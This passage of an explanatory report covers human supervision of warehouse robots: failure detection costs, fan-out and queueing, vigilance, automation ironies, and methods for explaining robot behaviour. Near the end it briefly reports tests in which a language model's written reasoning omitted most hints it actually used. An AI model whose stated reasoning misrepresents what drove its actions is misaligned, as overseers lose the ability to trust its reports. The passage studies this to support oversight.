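The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on cost. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 picks would fail, and a detector catches 16 of them but also flags 98 good picks. Only 14 percent of its 114 requests for help are justified. At $0.10 each, the requests cost $11.40 and could prevent $80 of damage if a failure costs $5. If a failure costs $0.50, they could prevent only $8, less than they cost. A helper who finds nothing wrong six times out of seven may also start answering without looking closely, which raises the helper's error rate and therefore the threshold for asking.

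### Failures that trigger no request

All these methods depend on failure leaving some trace in the robot's software, which does not always happen. In simulated examples from *SAFE*, two models failed to grasp an object and went on to "place" it anyway. The separate detector caught both cases, but the models showed no sign of having detected the miss. Seligmann and colleagues say that their detector can miss failures in which the robot behaves consistently, such as stopping confidently or ignoring an instruction. It could therefore miss an arm that smoothly picks the wrong parcel.

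Unfamiliar objects pose a different problem, because help is most valuable with them but past data is least useful for interpreting their scores. Plus One Robotics mentions loose trash from broken packaging, long rolls of paper tangled up with parcels, and holiday wrapping that changes the look of ordinary boxes. At the site where 64 percent of picks led to a request, the system coped fairly well with unfamiliar items because it asked for help after a pick had failed, instead of predicting the failure from a score. Asking afterward is a good approach if the parcel stays on the heap, but it is too late if a fragile item such as a jar has already broken.

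The software may also detect a failure without identifying its cause. Plus One Robotics gives the example of a suction cup that is wearing out. The arm fails at one pick after another, and each time the system asks a crew chief which parcel to try next. A crew chief who only answers these requests will keep choosing parcels the cup cannot hold, but an experienced one may recognize the pattern and call for a new cup.

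Failures that appear only later are the hardest to catch. Suppose an arm grips a carton slightly too hard and cracks a bottle inside. The carton leaves the heap, reaches the belt and scans correctly, so the arm logs a success and, by its own criteria, has no reason to ask for help. A packer finds the leak 20 minutes later, or a customer does the next day. If engineers train the next model on the log, they will teach it that this grip works. To prevent this, the site has to link each damage report to the pick that caused it and correct the record.

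### Checks that do not depend on the robot's judgment

Researchers who build these detectors do not claim that they are enough on their own. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) introduces another detector and describes it as one part of a larger system that may also need hardware constraints or higher-level supervision. Seligmann and colleagues say that a robot working around people cannot rely on their detector alone for safety.

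A parcel-picking site can add checks that work the same way however confident the robot is. Each one catches some errors and misses others.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in the suction line | An empty or leaking cup | A wrong or damaged item |
| Scale after the arm | A missing item, or two items stuck together | A wrong item of the same weight |
| Barcode scan after the arm | A wrong item | Damage inside the box |
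| Fixed limits on force and speed | Nothing, but they reduce the harm from any error | The error itself |
| Random inspection by a person | Anything visible, including errors nobody predicted | Most individual errors, because it covers few picks |

The checks are most useful when they fail for different reasons. A scale can catch a camera's mistakes because its reading doesn't depend on how the box looks, whereas a second camera running the same vision model adds little because it will probably get the same boxes wrong.

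Random inspection is the only check in the table that can estimate how often the robot is confidently wrong in ways nobody has thought of. The site has to sample from all picks, without selecting them by score. Suppose it inspects one in every 200 of 100,000 picks, which costs $50 at $0.10 per inspection. If those 500 inspections find five errors for which the robot did not ask for help, the true rate of such errors is probably between 0.3 and 2.3 percent, or about 300 to 2,300 bad picks in the whole batch. At $5 per bad pick, even the lower figure would mean about $1,500 in losses.

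## How many machines one person can supervise

A warehouse whose robots signal when they need help has to decide how many robots to assign to each person. Doubling the number halves the labor cost per robot, so employers have a reason to raise it. The limit depends on how often the robots need attention, how long each problem takes, and whether the supervisor also has to find problems that no robot has reported.

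### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise without leaving them waiting too long for attention. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time is roughly how long a person then needs to get it working well again.

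fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the person is helping while the others run unattended.

Suppose a robot arm makes 600 picks an hour if someone always answers its calls for help at once. It needs help with 2 percent of its picks, and each answer takes 20 seconds. It therefore calls 12 times an hour, or once every 300 seconds, and runs unattended for 280 of those seconds. Its fan-out is 280 ÷ 20 + 1, or 15. A supervisor with 15 of these arms would have no free time, and some arms would have to wait unless each call came just as the previous one ended.

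A higher fan-out does not always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. At 300 picks an hour, the same arm would need help half as often, and one person could supervise 30 of them. Together they would still make 9,000 picks an hour, the same as 15 arms at full speed.

### Why robots wait

Real calls come in bunches. If they arrive at random and some take much longer to answer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the supervisor starts on a call:

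average wait = answering time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of the supervisor's time spent on calls. With 10 arms, it is two-thirds. The average wait is 40 seconds with 10 arms, 80 seconds with 12, and 280 seconds with 14. The last two arms add far more waiting than the two before them because a supervisor who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

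This formula assumes that calls come from an endless supply of robots. In a real fleet, an arm that is already waiting cannot call again, so calls become less frequent as the queue grows. Engineers use a different version of the model for a fixed number of machines that share one mechanic. The table applies both versions to the arms above.

| Arms | Average wait, endless supply | Average wait, fixed number | Supervisor busy, fixed number | Picks per hour, fixed number |
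|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 s | 21 s | 62% | 5,600 |
| 12 | 80 s | 31 s | 73% | 6,500 |
| 14 | 280 s | 44 s | 81% | 7,300 |
| 20 | Grows without limit | 112 s | 97% | 8,700 |

The waits are shorter in the fixed-number version only because more arms are standing still. Increasing the number of arms from 14 to 20 adds about 1,400 picks an hour, or roughly 230 for each extra arm, compared with 600 for an arm that never waits. An employer might accept this smaller gain if arms are cheap and an idle one harms nobody. It would be a bad choice for mobile robots that might block a fire door while they wait.

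Both versions also assume that the arms call independently of each other, but a network fault can make them all call at once. Suppose the wireless link fails for a minute and all 12 arms need to be checked before they resume. At 20 seconds per check, the last arm waits 220 seconds and the average wait is 110 seconds. If each check takes two minutes because the supervisor has to work out what the arm was holding, the last arm waits 22 minutes. A site that staffs for the average hour will have too few people when this happens.

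### What the simple formula leaves out

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula on people who raced each other for prize money, using simulated robots to search mazes. Each person had 18 robots. On average, 1.5 were making progress at any time if the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 if they could plan a way around nearby obstacles. The second average rose to 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 on a low-resolution display that forced people to scroll. A fan-out figure measured at a site with few obstacles and a good interface may therefore be far too high for another site with the same robots.

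The researchers had first tried to measure neglect time in advance by releasing a robot and timing how long it made progress. The results were consistently too high. People redirected robots heading for a dead end before they got stuck, and often gave robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them with longer ones.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the fleet. According to Olsen and Wood, it includes choosing which robot to help and recalling what that robot was doing, as well as solving the problem and entering a command. In one test, people could keep 4.4 slow robots going but only 1.6 fast ones, and the calculated effort per interaction was about 40 percent higher with the slow robots. The same increase would lengthen the 20-second answer in the earlier example to 28 seconds and lower the ceiling from 15 arms to 11.

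Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Machines wait while the supervisor helps others, and also when the supervisor has not yet noticed a problem. If each arm in the example went unnoticed for 20 seconds every time it needed help, fan-out would fall from 15 to 8.

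Cummings and Mitchell took their waiting times from a simulation in which one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67 percent, mainly because trouble went unnoticed. Even in a highly automated version, where people had to step in only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent. The simulation always used four drones, so these results are predictions from a formula, but they suggest that noticing a problem can limit a supervisor more than solving it does.

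The same paper cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the picking example, a supervisor reaches that level at about 10 or 11 arms, below the theoretical 15.

### Watching for trouble nobody has reported

A supervisor who only answers calls can look away between them. Watching for unreported trouble is a separate job, because the supervisor gets no signal of where or when to look. If watching takes a quarter of the hour and the supervisor is to stay below 70 percent busy, only 45 percent of the hour is left for calls, which is enough for 6 arms.

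People are also bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in even steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. A warehouse screen is more varied than Mackworth's dial, but the event a supervisor needs to catch may come once a month instead of several times an hour.

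Giving the supervisor fewer robots doesn't solve this problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded. Someone watching three reliable robots all night may be slower to notice an oil leak than a colleague who has been fairly busy.

The European Union's machinery regulation addresses this weakness with its rule against monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The rule is one of several principles that manufacturers must consider when reducing an operator's fatigue and stress "to the minimum possible", so it is not an absolute ban. It protects "operators", a term that covers people who operate or move machinery and probably includes a supervisor who sends a robot to a safe position.

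A job answering calls passes the concentration test fairly easily. It may do less well under a neighboring principle, avoiding a work rate set by the machine, because the robots determine when the calls come. A job watching 60 camera pictures for anything unusual fails the concentration test. The regulation tries to prevent this by requiring autonomous mobile machines to alert the supervisor to danger. But some failures trigger no alert, as with the arm that cracks a bottle, and an employer may still expect the supervisor to catch them.

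The regulation also requires that the information needed to control a machine not overload the operator, but it sets no maximum number of machines per person. A manufacturer can meet this requirement for one robot, or for the fleet size it planned for, and the warehouse can then assign three times as many robots to one person.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* why a person may be badly placed to take over from a machine. Her argument has four main premises.

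1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. People are left with the rest, which include the hardest cases.
2. Skills fade without use. An operator who rarely intervenes becomes slower and clumsier at intervening, and also loses the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, because people keep and develop that knowledge by using it and seeing the results.
3. People cannot keep watching effectively for events that hardly ever happen. An alarm can do the watching for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.
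4. The operator has to take over when something is already wrong. This calls for more skill than normal running does, and the operator may first have to work out what the machine has been doing.

Together these imply that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

Vigilance experiments such as Mackworth's support the third premise well. The evidence on fading skills is more mixed. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, even among those who said they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. If warehouse supervisors are similar, they will remember how to steer a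 robot but may struggle to work out why it stopped.

A 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris also suggests that taking over from a computer is difficult. People made navigation decisions with different amounts of computer assistance. When the computer failed, those who had left the decisions entirely to it took longer to decide, and understood the situation less well, than those who had been deciding unaided.

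Bainbridge's argument applies unevenly to warehouses. The supervisor of 10 picking arms handles up to 120 calls an hour and gets plenty of practice at choosing parcels. The same person might see a tipped robot twice a year, and the argument applies fully to that case.

The time a supervisor takes to answer each call also affects staffing as robots improve. Suppose better software cuts the share of picks needing help from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. If each call still took 20 seconds, one person could in theory supervise 150 arms. But the calls that disappear will mostly be the easy ones. If the remaining calls take a minute each, the limit is 50 arms, and the supervisor will spend the whole shift on hard cases, with each robot calling less than once every 45 minutes.

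### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, the more a machine normally does for people, the worse they should perform when it fails. Researchers disagree about how general this effect is.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is low when a machine only highlights a stuck robot, and high when it chooses and carries out the remedy. As the degree rose, people's routine performance improved and their workload tended to fall, but they performed worse after a failure. Some researchers call this the "lumberjack" effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The decline was most serious when the machine recommended or chose actions instead of only presenting information.

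Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning (2020) questioned whether this carries over from fairly simple laboratory tasks to complex work. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear control room and did not find the predicted trade-off. Professional operators have years of training, and a real plant gives them many sources of information about what the automation is doing. Either could protect them from the trade-off seen in short laboratory tasks.

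Onnasch and some of her co-authors replied that the study did not properly test the effect. Realistic simulator studies also tend to use few crews, so they can easily miss a real difference.

The meta-analysis is probably the better guide to how a new supervisor will perform if they learned the job in two weeks and see the robots only through one screen, since that person is more like a laboratory volunteer than a nuclear operator. Jamieson and Skraaning's results give good reason to doubt that the trade-off always holds. With enough training and a good view of the process, people may be able to keep the benefits of automation without performing worse when it fails.

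Even if the trade-off is real, more automation can still be worthwhile. If it saves the supervisor 5 seconds on each of 1,000 calls a day but adds 2 minutes to handling one failure a day, the net saving is still 81 minutes. That comparison works only if the delay does no harm beyond the lost time. If someone is trapped under a rack, a 2-minute delay could do harm that far outweighs the time saved.

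### Alarm floods

Operators in process plants, such as refineries, have long had to deal with too many alarms at once. In July 1994 an explosion injured workers at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. According to the British safety regulator's investigation, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Their displays also gave them no good overview of the process. Each alarm may have been accurate, but there were so many that the operators could not identify the cause.

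A widely used guide from EEMUA, an engineering users' association based in Britain, suggests that an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable in steady operation, and that fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after an upset should be manageable.

The supervisor of 10 picking arms gets up to 20 calls in ten minutes, which would count as a flood if they were alarms. This workload is manageable because each call comes with a picture and a question that the supervisor can answer without knowing anything about the other arms. When an alarm goes off, the supervisor has to diagnose the problem, often by comparing that alarm with others. A site that counts calls and alarms together will therefore misjudge the workload.

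If a network fault disconnects 200 mobile robots and each reports it separately, the supervisor gets 200 messages about one problem. Answering them one at a time would be useless, because the remedy is to restore the network. The fleet management software should group these messages into a single alarm that gives the likely cause and lists the affected robots. It should keep any different message separate, because one of those robots may also have dropped its load.

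### Four robots underground

A competition run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, was a field test of one person supervising several robots. Teams sent robots into an unfamiliar underground course to find objects such as backpacks and dummies of survivors. Only one person on each team could command the robots or submit reports during the one-hour final in September 2021. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third with two wheeled and two four-legged robots.

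The team deployed only four robots so that the supervisor could keep track of them. A larger fleet might have explored faster, but the supervisor would have been less able to deal with any one robot's problems. The robots also explored without waiting for orders. In earlier rounds, some other teams had relied heavily on their supervisors to coordinate the robots, according to the same team's earlier account, *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021).

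After launching the robots, the supervisor took direct control five times, for an average of 217 seconds each. In two of these interventions, the supervisor steered robots through a narrow cave corridor and through fog, which led to eight of the team's 18 finds. Two others only kept robots from leaving the course, which the software should have prevented. In the last, the supervisor tried to steer a robot down some stairs and failed because the connection kept dropping.

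The four robots ran for about 176 minutes in total between launches and breakdowns, and the supervisor steered them for 18. The simple formula gives a fan-out of almost 10, but the supervisor was already overloaded with four. The robots passed six objects that their software failed to report. Information about three of these reached the supervisor, who missed them because of the workload. The formula's estimate was too high because steering was a small part of the job. The supervisor also watched live video, sorted real finds from false ones and corrected their positions on the map.

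A supervisor who is steering one robot has little attention left for three others. One robot slipped on a rock and fell 22 seconds after the supervisor started steering another toward the stairs, though closer attention might not have prevented the fall.

This was a single run by a well-prepared team, and searching a cave under time pressure is harder than running a warehouse. The robots also had no human coworkers to avoid. The run is still evidence that robots that rarely need steering can fully occupy a person.

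### What helps

The most direct remedy is to reduce the number of calls, either by using better robots or by letting them skip doubtful parcels. The others make the supervisor better at handling the remaining calls.

Practice should concentrate on the rare cases. Team MARBLE held full-scale rehearsals in a mine, a parking garage and a university building, partly to help its people perform more consistently. Its third-place finish is weak evidence for rehearsals, since it wasn't compared with a team that had skipped them. Casner's results suggest that supervisors need to practice diagnosis more than steering. A trainer could replay a recorded fault, such as the worn suction cup that looks like a series of difficult parcels, and stop before the cause becomes obvious. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so supervisors also need to learn general ways of diagnosing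 problems.

Ranking calls shortens the wait for the important ones. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, argue that systems with time-critical tasks need to help people direct their attention to the right task at the right time. When calls take different amounts of time, a good rule is to divide the cost of each minute's delay by the time the answer takes, and start with the highest result. Suppose one idle arm loses $0.10 a minute and needs a 20-second answer, while another is blocking a conveyor, loses $0.60 a minute and needs a 60-second answer. Answering the conveyor call first costs $0.10 in delay to the idle arm, whereas the reverse order costs $0.20 in delay to the conveyor. The tests of ranking software described earlier found gains in games and simulations, but much smaller ones with real robot arms.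 Calls about danger to people should go first regardless of the calculation.

Alarm limits can prevent floods of alarms if the site meets them by fixing faulty sensors and grouping messages with a common cause. If the site hides alarms until the count is low enough, it may hide an important one. The limits in the EEMUA guide are sensible targets, but meeting them doesn't show that a site is safe.

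There is good evidence for rotating people whose only task is watching. Mackworth found that people who watched in half-hour turns, with a rest between, kept detecting signals at about their initial rate. A supervisor could alternate between screens and work on the floor, which would also help them recognize on camera what they have seen up close. But a 3-minute handover every half-hour would use a tenth of the time, and the new person may not know, for example, that robot 14 has been drifting to the left all morning.

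Two supervisors often do better sharing one queue than each handling their own robots. If each has 12 of the picking arms, the average wait is 80 seconds in the endless-supply version of the model. If they share all 24, it falls to about 36 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has calls waiting. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs of this spare capacity in an experiment with several operators, and their simulation suggested that people may be more effective when they work below their maximum. The gain shrinks if each supervisor has to keep track of 24 robots instead of 12, so sharing suits self-contained calls better than faults that require some knowledge of the robot's history.

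## What counts as explaining a machine's behaviour

A supervisor spends part of their time on any robot working out what it is doing. Suppose robot 9 has stopped in an empty aisle while carrying a rack to a picking station. The supervisor can let it wait, send it another way, or stop it and ask someone to walk over. The camera shows only bare floor, so it doesn't help the supervisor choose.

In this example, the fleet manager has reserved the next junction for three other robots, and robot 9 will move again in 40 seconds, so the supervisor should leave it alone. But the situation would look the same to the supervisor if the robot had lost track of its position, or if its scanner had mistaken a smear for an obstacle, and in those cases waiting would not help.

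### What the supervisor could learn about robot 9

Vendors use "transparent" and "explainable" for several different things. The table separates them.

| Kind of information | What it could be for robot 9 | Use to the supervisor now |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency: how far an interface shows the machine's state, intention and expected result | "Waiting for junction C, moving in 40 seconds" | Usually enough to leave the robot alone |
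| Explanation: an answer to why the machine did, or will do, one thing and not another | "A detour would arrive 20 seconds later" | Helps if the supervisor is thinking of rerouting it |
| Predictability: how well a person can anticipate the machine | Robots here always pause before a busy junction | The supervisor may not need to look at all |
| Interpretability: how far a person can follow the workings of the software model itself | The formula that ranks robots at junctions | Little, though an engineer could use it to fix a bad wait that recurs every day |
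| Log for investigators | Sensor readings, software version and time of the stop | None, but it may matter after an accident |

A machine can have any of these without the others. A supervisor who has watched many pauses at junction C can predict the next one without knowing the reason for it. An engineer may fully understand the ranking formula while the supervisor's screen shows only a stationary dot.

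The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report written largely with military operations in mind, distinguishes a display that shows what a system is doing in real time from a later explanation of its reasoning. Its committee expected people under time pressure to decide mainly from the display, and expected explanations mostly to improve their understanding for the next occasion. This fits the case of robot 9, where a supervisor who spends 20 seconds reading an explanation has used up half the wait. But a fleet manager plans routes in advance, so a supervisor with a quiet moment could ask it about a wait that has not happened yet.

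### Situation awareness and the transparency model

Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of situation awareness, which the National Academies also use, has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, a supervisor sees that robot 9 has stopped; at the second, understands that it is giving way; and at the third, expects it to move in 40 seconds. A supervisor who reaches only the first level might send a technician into an aisle where the robot is about to move.

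Endsley's levels describe what a person knows. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used them to work out what an interface should show. Their model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, also has three levels:

- Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions: "Waiting at junction C on the way to station 3."
- Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it is working under: "Robots 22, 31 and 37 cross first."
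- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is: "Should move in 40 seconds and arrive in 90."

In Endsley's account each level builds on the one before, but an interface can skip a level. Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough under time pressure. Most supervisors can turn to something else once they know that robot 9 is waiting and should move in 40 seconds. If the prediction fails and the robot is still there after a minute, the supervisor needs to know what it was waiting for.

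The researchers expected a more transparent interface to make people trust an unreliable machine less, not to increase trust in general. People would then accept the machine's decisions when it was right and override them when it was wrong.

More information also takes longer to read. If reading all three levels takes six seconds per robot, a supervisor with 60 robots needs six minutes to check them all, and most of the information is out of date by then. A better display might mark waiting robots with a color and add text only when a wait exceeds its predicted length.

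### Why this route and not that one

A supervisor who asks "Why is robot 9 waiting?" may want to know why it doesn't drive on, why it doesn't take a detour, or why the other robots don't wait instead. A contrastive explanation answers a question that names the alternative.

People seem to ask contrastive questions about plans. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people automated plans in three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 were "why" questions, and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive questions about a particular decision. The most common questions, with 75 examples, were about why an action was in the plan at all. The sample is small, but the result is lopsided enough to be a reasonable guide for designers.

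To answer such a question, the software adds the alternative to the planning problem as a constraint, solves the problem again with the same planner, and compares the new plan with the original. The results for robot 9 might be as follows.

| Plan | Robot 9 arrives after | Delay to other robots | Total time lost compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 40 seconds, then drive on | 90 s | None | None |
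| Drive on now | 50 s | 60 s (three robots, 20 s each) | 20 s |
| Detour through aisle 6 | 110 s | 15 s (robot 40) | 35 s |

Robot 9 does not drive on now because doing so would save it 40 seconds but make the other three robots lose 60. If all the deliveries are equally urgent, the supervisor has no reason to interfere.

But the rack may have to reach the station within 80 seconds to catch a truck. The original plan would miss the truck by 10 seconds, while driving on now would leave 30 seconds to spare. The supervisor learns from the comparison that the planner did not take the deadline into account, and can then change the priorities so that the other three robots give way. Krarup and colleagues accept that people may end up convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner produces.

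This method can answer only questions about things the planner represents. If the planner does not represent wet floors, for example, the method cannot answer "why not go around the wet patch?" Replanning also shows what follows from the planner's map, goals and costs, but not how the planner searched for a solution. If the planner took shortcuts to save computing time, the second plan may be better than the first, in which case the correct explanation is that the robot had no good reason to wait.

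In *Explaining Path Plan Optimality*, Brandão, Coles and Magazzeni approach the same question differently, with methods that find the changes to the map that would make the expected route the best one. For robot 9, the change might be to a speed limit. Aisle 6 is 40 meters long and has a limit of 0.5 m/s, so crossing it takes 80 of the detour's 110 seconds. At 1 m/s the detour would take 70 seconds, 20 fewer than waiting, and would save 5 seconds overall even if robot 40 still lost 15. The supervisor may remember that someone set the limit because of a spill that has since been cleaned up. Correcting the limit would improve later plans as well as this one.

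### Conflicts between many routes

A planner that coordinates many robots can produce reasons why a robot is waiting as a by-product of planning. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, describe how one common method works. It first plans a route for each robot, ignoring the others, then looks for collisions. If robots 9 and 22 would both be at junction C in second 12, it creates two versions of the plan, one that bars robot 9 from the junction in that second and one that bars robot 22. It replans the barred robot's route in each version and continues until it finds a plan without collisions.

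The bar on robot 9 is part of the reason it waits. A full answer would also include why the planner made robot 9 wait instead of robot 22, so the software would have to keep the rejected plan or recompute it. Waits can also form a chain. If robot 9 is waiting for robot 22, which is waiting for robot 31, which has a strap in its wheel, then "waiting for robot 22" is true but useless to the supervisor, who needs to know about the strap.

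Kottinger and colleagues mainly studied a different question: how a supervisor can check that a whole plan is free of collisions before approving it. They divide the plan into periods in which no two robots' paths cross, and draw one picture for each period. People spot crossing lines easily, so a supervisor can check each picture at a glance. If robot 22 passes through junction C at second 10 and robot 9 follows at second 14, they don't collide, but their lines cross, so the plan needs a second picture.

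A plan that takes few pictures may require longer routes, because robots must avoid places that others have recently used. Finding such a plan is NP-hard even with two robots, so computing time can grow very quickly as the map gets larger. The researchers report that their most practical method takes about as long as ordinary planning and needs far fewer pictures, although it can miss a solution that exists. For several hundred robots whose routes cross constantly, pictures of single junctions would probably be more useful than pictures of the whole floor.

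Researchers are still working out how to store this information in a usable form. In *maPO*, Muppasani, Dey and colleagues propose a common structure for the raw records these planners produce, because existing tools each handle only one kind of explanation.

### Correcting the supervisor's picture of the robot

Sometimes the plan is sensible and the supervisor has the facts wrong. Model reconciliation finds where the supervisor's beliefs about the robot's task differ from the model in the robot's software, then corrects those beliefs by supplying the missing fact. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey of the field, contrasts this with replanning, which adds the supervisor's constraint to the software's model.

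*Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a new warehouse employee who is puzzled when a robot with a full battery drives to its charging station. The employee doesn't know that the station is also where fragile boxes go for inspection. Listing everything the robot's software assumes would overwhelm the employee, so the researchers looked for the shortest message that would resolve the confusion.

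The researchers recruited 45 people online and showed them simulated journeys by such a robot. Participants marked which movements made no sense to them, both before and after reading explanatory messages from a set of seven. The researchers trained a simple model to predict those judgments from the movement and the messages. It scored 0.935, where 1 is perfect, on answers not used in training. The model also predicted that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would be enough by itself, because people would infer that this box was fragile.

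The study shows that software can learn which facts make a robot's behavior seem sensible to people who start with similar beliefs. It doesn't show that those people would supervise the robot well, because they only labeled its movements. The researchers also excluded seven participants who found nothing puzzling in the first journey, so the results describe people who were initially confused.

### Robots that move as the supervisor expects

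A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by behaving predictably. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues tested a version of this in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018).

A robot's safe set contains every combination of position and direction from which it can still avoid an obstacle. Supervisors have a rough mental version of this set, which tends to be more cautious. When a robot crosses the boundary of the supervisor's set but stays within its own, the supervisor intervenes even though the robot was about to turn. The researchers estimated each supervisor's boundary from the points at which that person intervened, then made the robots turn there. If a robot then drives past that boundary, the supervisor has good reason to think it has failed to detect the obstacle.

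Twelve people took part, and the main analysis appears to cover 11 of them. They first steered a simulated robot for a minute, then watched robots approach obstacles and chose when to intervene. Finally, they supervised three teams of robots that each detected an obstacle 80 percent of the time. Participants lost points for removing an obstacle and twice as many for a crash.

| How the robots avoided obstacles | Needless interventions per trial |
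|---|---|
| At the last safe moment | 12.54 |
| At the boundary learned from that supervisor | 7.31 |
| As if every obstacle were twice its size | 4.68 |

Both cautious methods significantly reduced needless interventions, with no significant difference between them. People showed no clear preference for the personalized robots over the uniformly cautious ones. They also did not report significantly more trust in the personalized robots than in those that turned at the last moment. The study therefore supports making robots turn early, but gives little reason to fit them to each supervisor, except that doing so allowed somewhat shorter detours for most participants.

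A similar idea might help with robot 9. If robots always stopped in a marked bay to give way, a robot standing anywhere else would be worth checking.

### Plausible but false

An explanation is faithful if it states what caused the behaviour. Suppose the screen displays "giving way to pedestrian" whenever a robot stops without reporting a fault. If robot 9 has stopped because of a smeared scanner, the message is plausible but wrong, and the supervisor will wait for a pedestrian who isn't there. If the real cause were the reserved junction, the same message would still be wrong but would do no harm, because the supervisor would leave the robot alone for either a pedestrian or a reserved junction.

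Methods that aim to reduce confusion can reward this kind of error. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't require its messages to be true, and call the resemblance between useful explanations and lies "troubling". People also don't reliably notice the difference. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information encouraged people to rely on a system.

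An engineer can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For example, the engineer can delete the reservation at junction C in a simulation and run the planner again. If robot 9 then drives on, the reservation was a cause. If it still waits, the explanation may be false, or something else may also have been stopping the robot, such as a closed fire door. If the door was closed, the engineer has to open it in the simulation as well.

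Vision systems often come with heat maps, which color the parts of an image that most affected the result. If robot 9 had stopped because its camera software detected a person, a heat map might show that the detection came from a jacket hanging on a rack. That map would help the supervisor, but it would show only where the evidence was, not why the software took it for a person. Some heat maps don't show even the location reliably. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the learned values inside image-recognition models and found that several popular methods still produced very similar maps. Those maps depended more on the outlines in the picture than on what the model had learned. Covering the jacket in the image and running the detector again would be a better test.

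Summaries written by a language model have the same weakness. NVIDIA's *Multi-Agent Warehouse AI Command Layer Enables Operational Excellence and Supply Chain Intelligence* describes an assistant that answers questions by retrieving equipment data and documents, and calls its recommendations "evidence-backed". This vendor description includes no test of whether the answers identify true causes. Robot 9's log might show a battery at 22 percent, a reservation at junction C and a stop, all within three seconds. If the reservation caused the stop, a summary that blamed the low battery would cite a real log entry and still be wrong.

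A safer design would use the language model only as a translator. The model would turn the supervisor's question into a constraint, the planner would compute an alternative plan under that constraint, and the model would describe how the two plans compare. The model could still mistranslate, so the screen should also show the constraint it used.

### Planners and learned policies

Engineers can recompute a planner's reasons if they have the map, orders, robot positions and software version it used at the time. If the site has kept only the route, the engineers will be explaining a different situation from the one in which robot 9 stopped.

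The behaviour of a learned policy, such as the vision-language-action models described earlier, is much harder to explain. If such a model controlled robot 9 and the robot stood still, the software would contain a very large set of learned numbers, none of which stands for "waiting for robot 22". There would be no reservation to delete and no list of rejected routes. The National Academies compare explaining this kind of software to explaining how to ride a bike.

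The failure detectors described earlier warn that a task is going wrong but give no reason. Bear Häon and colleagues (2025) made some progress towards explanation by finding patterns inside two vision-language-action models that correspond to ideas like speed and direction. When they strengthened a pattern, the robot's movement changed accordingly, in simulation and on a real arm. This passes the test of changing the cause and observing the effect, but it identifies only one influence on a movement and doesn't yet explain why a robot is waiting.

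Other developers have the robot put its reasoning into words. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 models reason in ordinary language before acting, which makes their behavior easier to follow. A supervisor might be satisfied with "the junction is busy, so I will wait" without knowing whether that reasoning caused the wait. In tests that Anthropic published the same year, researchers slipped hints into questions for language models that write out their reasoning. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. Those models were answering written questions, so robots may differ. A developer could test whether the written reason affects the robot's behavior by editing it and checking whether the robot still waits.

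Engineers can also test a learned policy by editing the camera image, for example by removing a pallet, and checking whether the vehicle then drives on. The result holds for that image and perhaps for similar ones. Unlike a planner's comparison, the test usually can't show how many seconds each alternative would have taken, because the policy never calculated those times.

For now, the practical solution is to use an ordinary planner for routes and waiting, and learned policies for tasks such as gripping. The supervisor can then get a checkable explanation of why robot 9 is standing in the aisle, even if nobody can say exactly why its arm used one grip rather than another.

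### What European law requires

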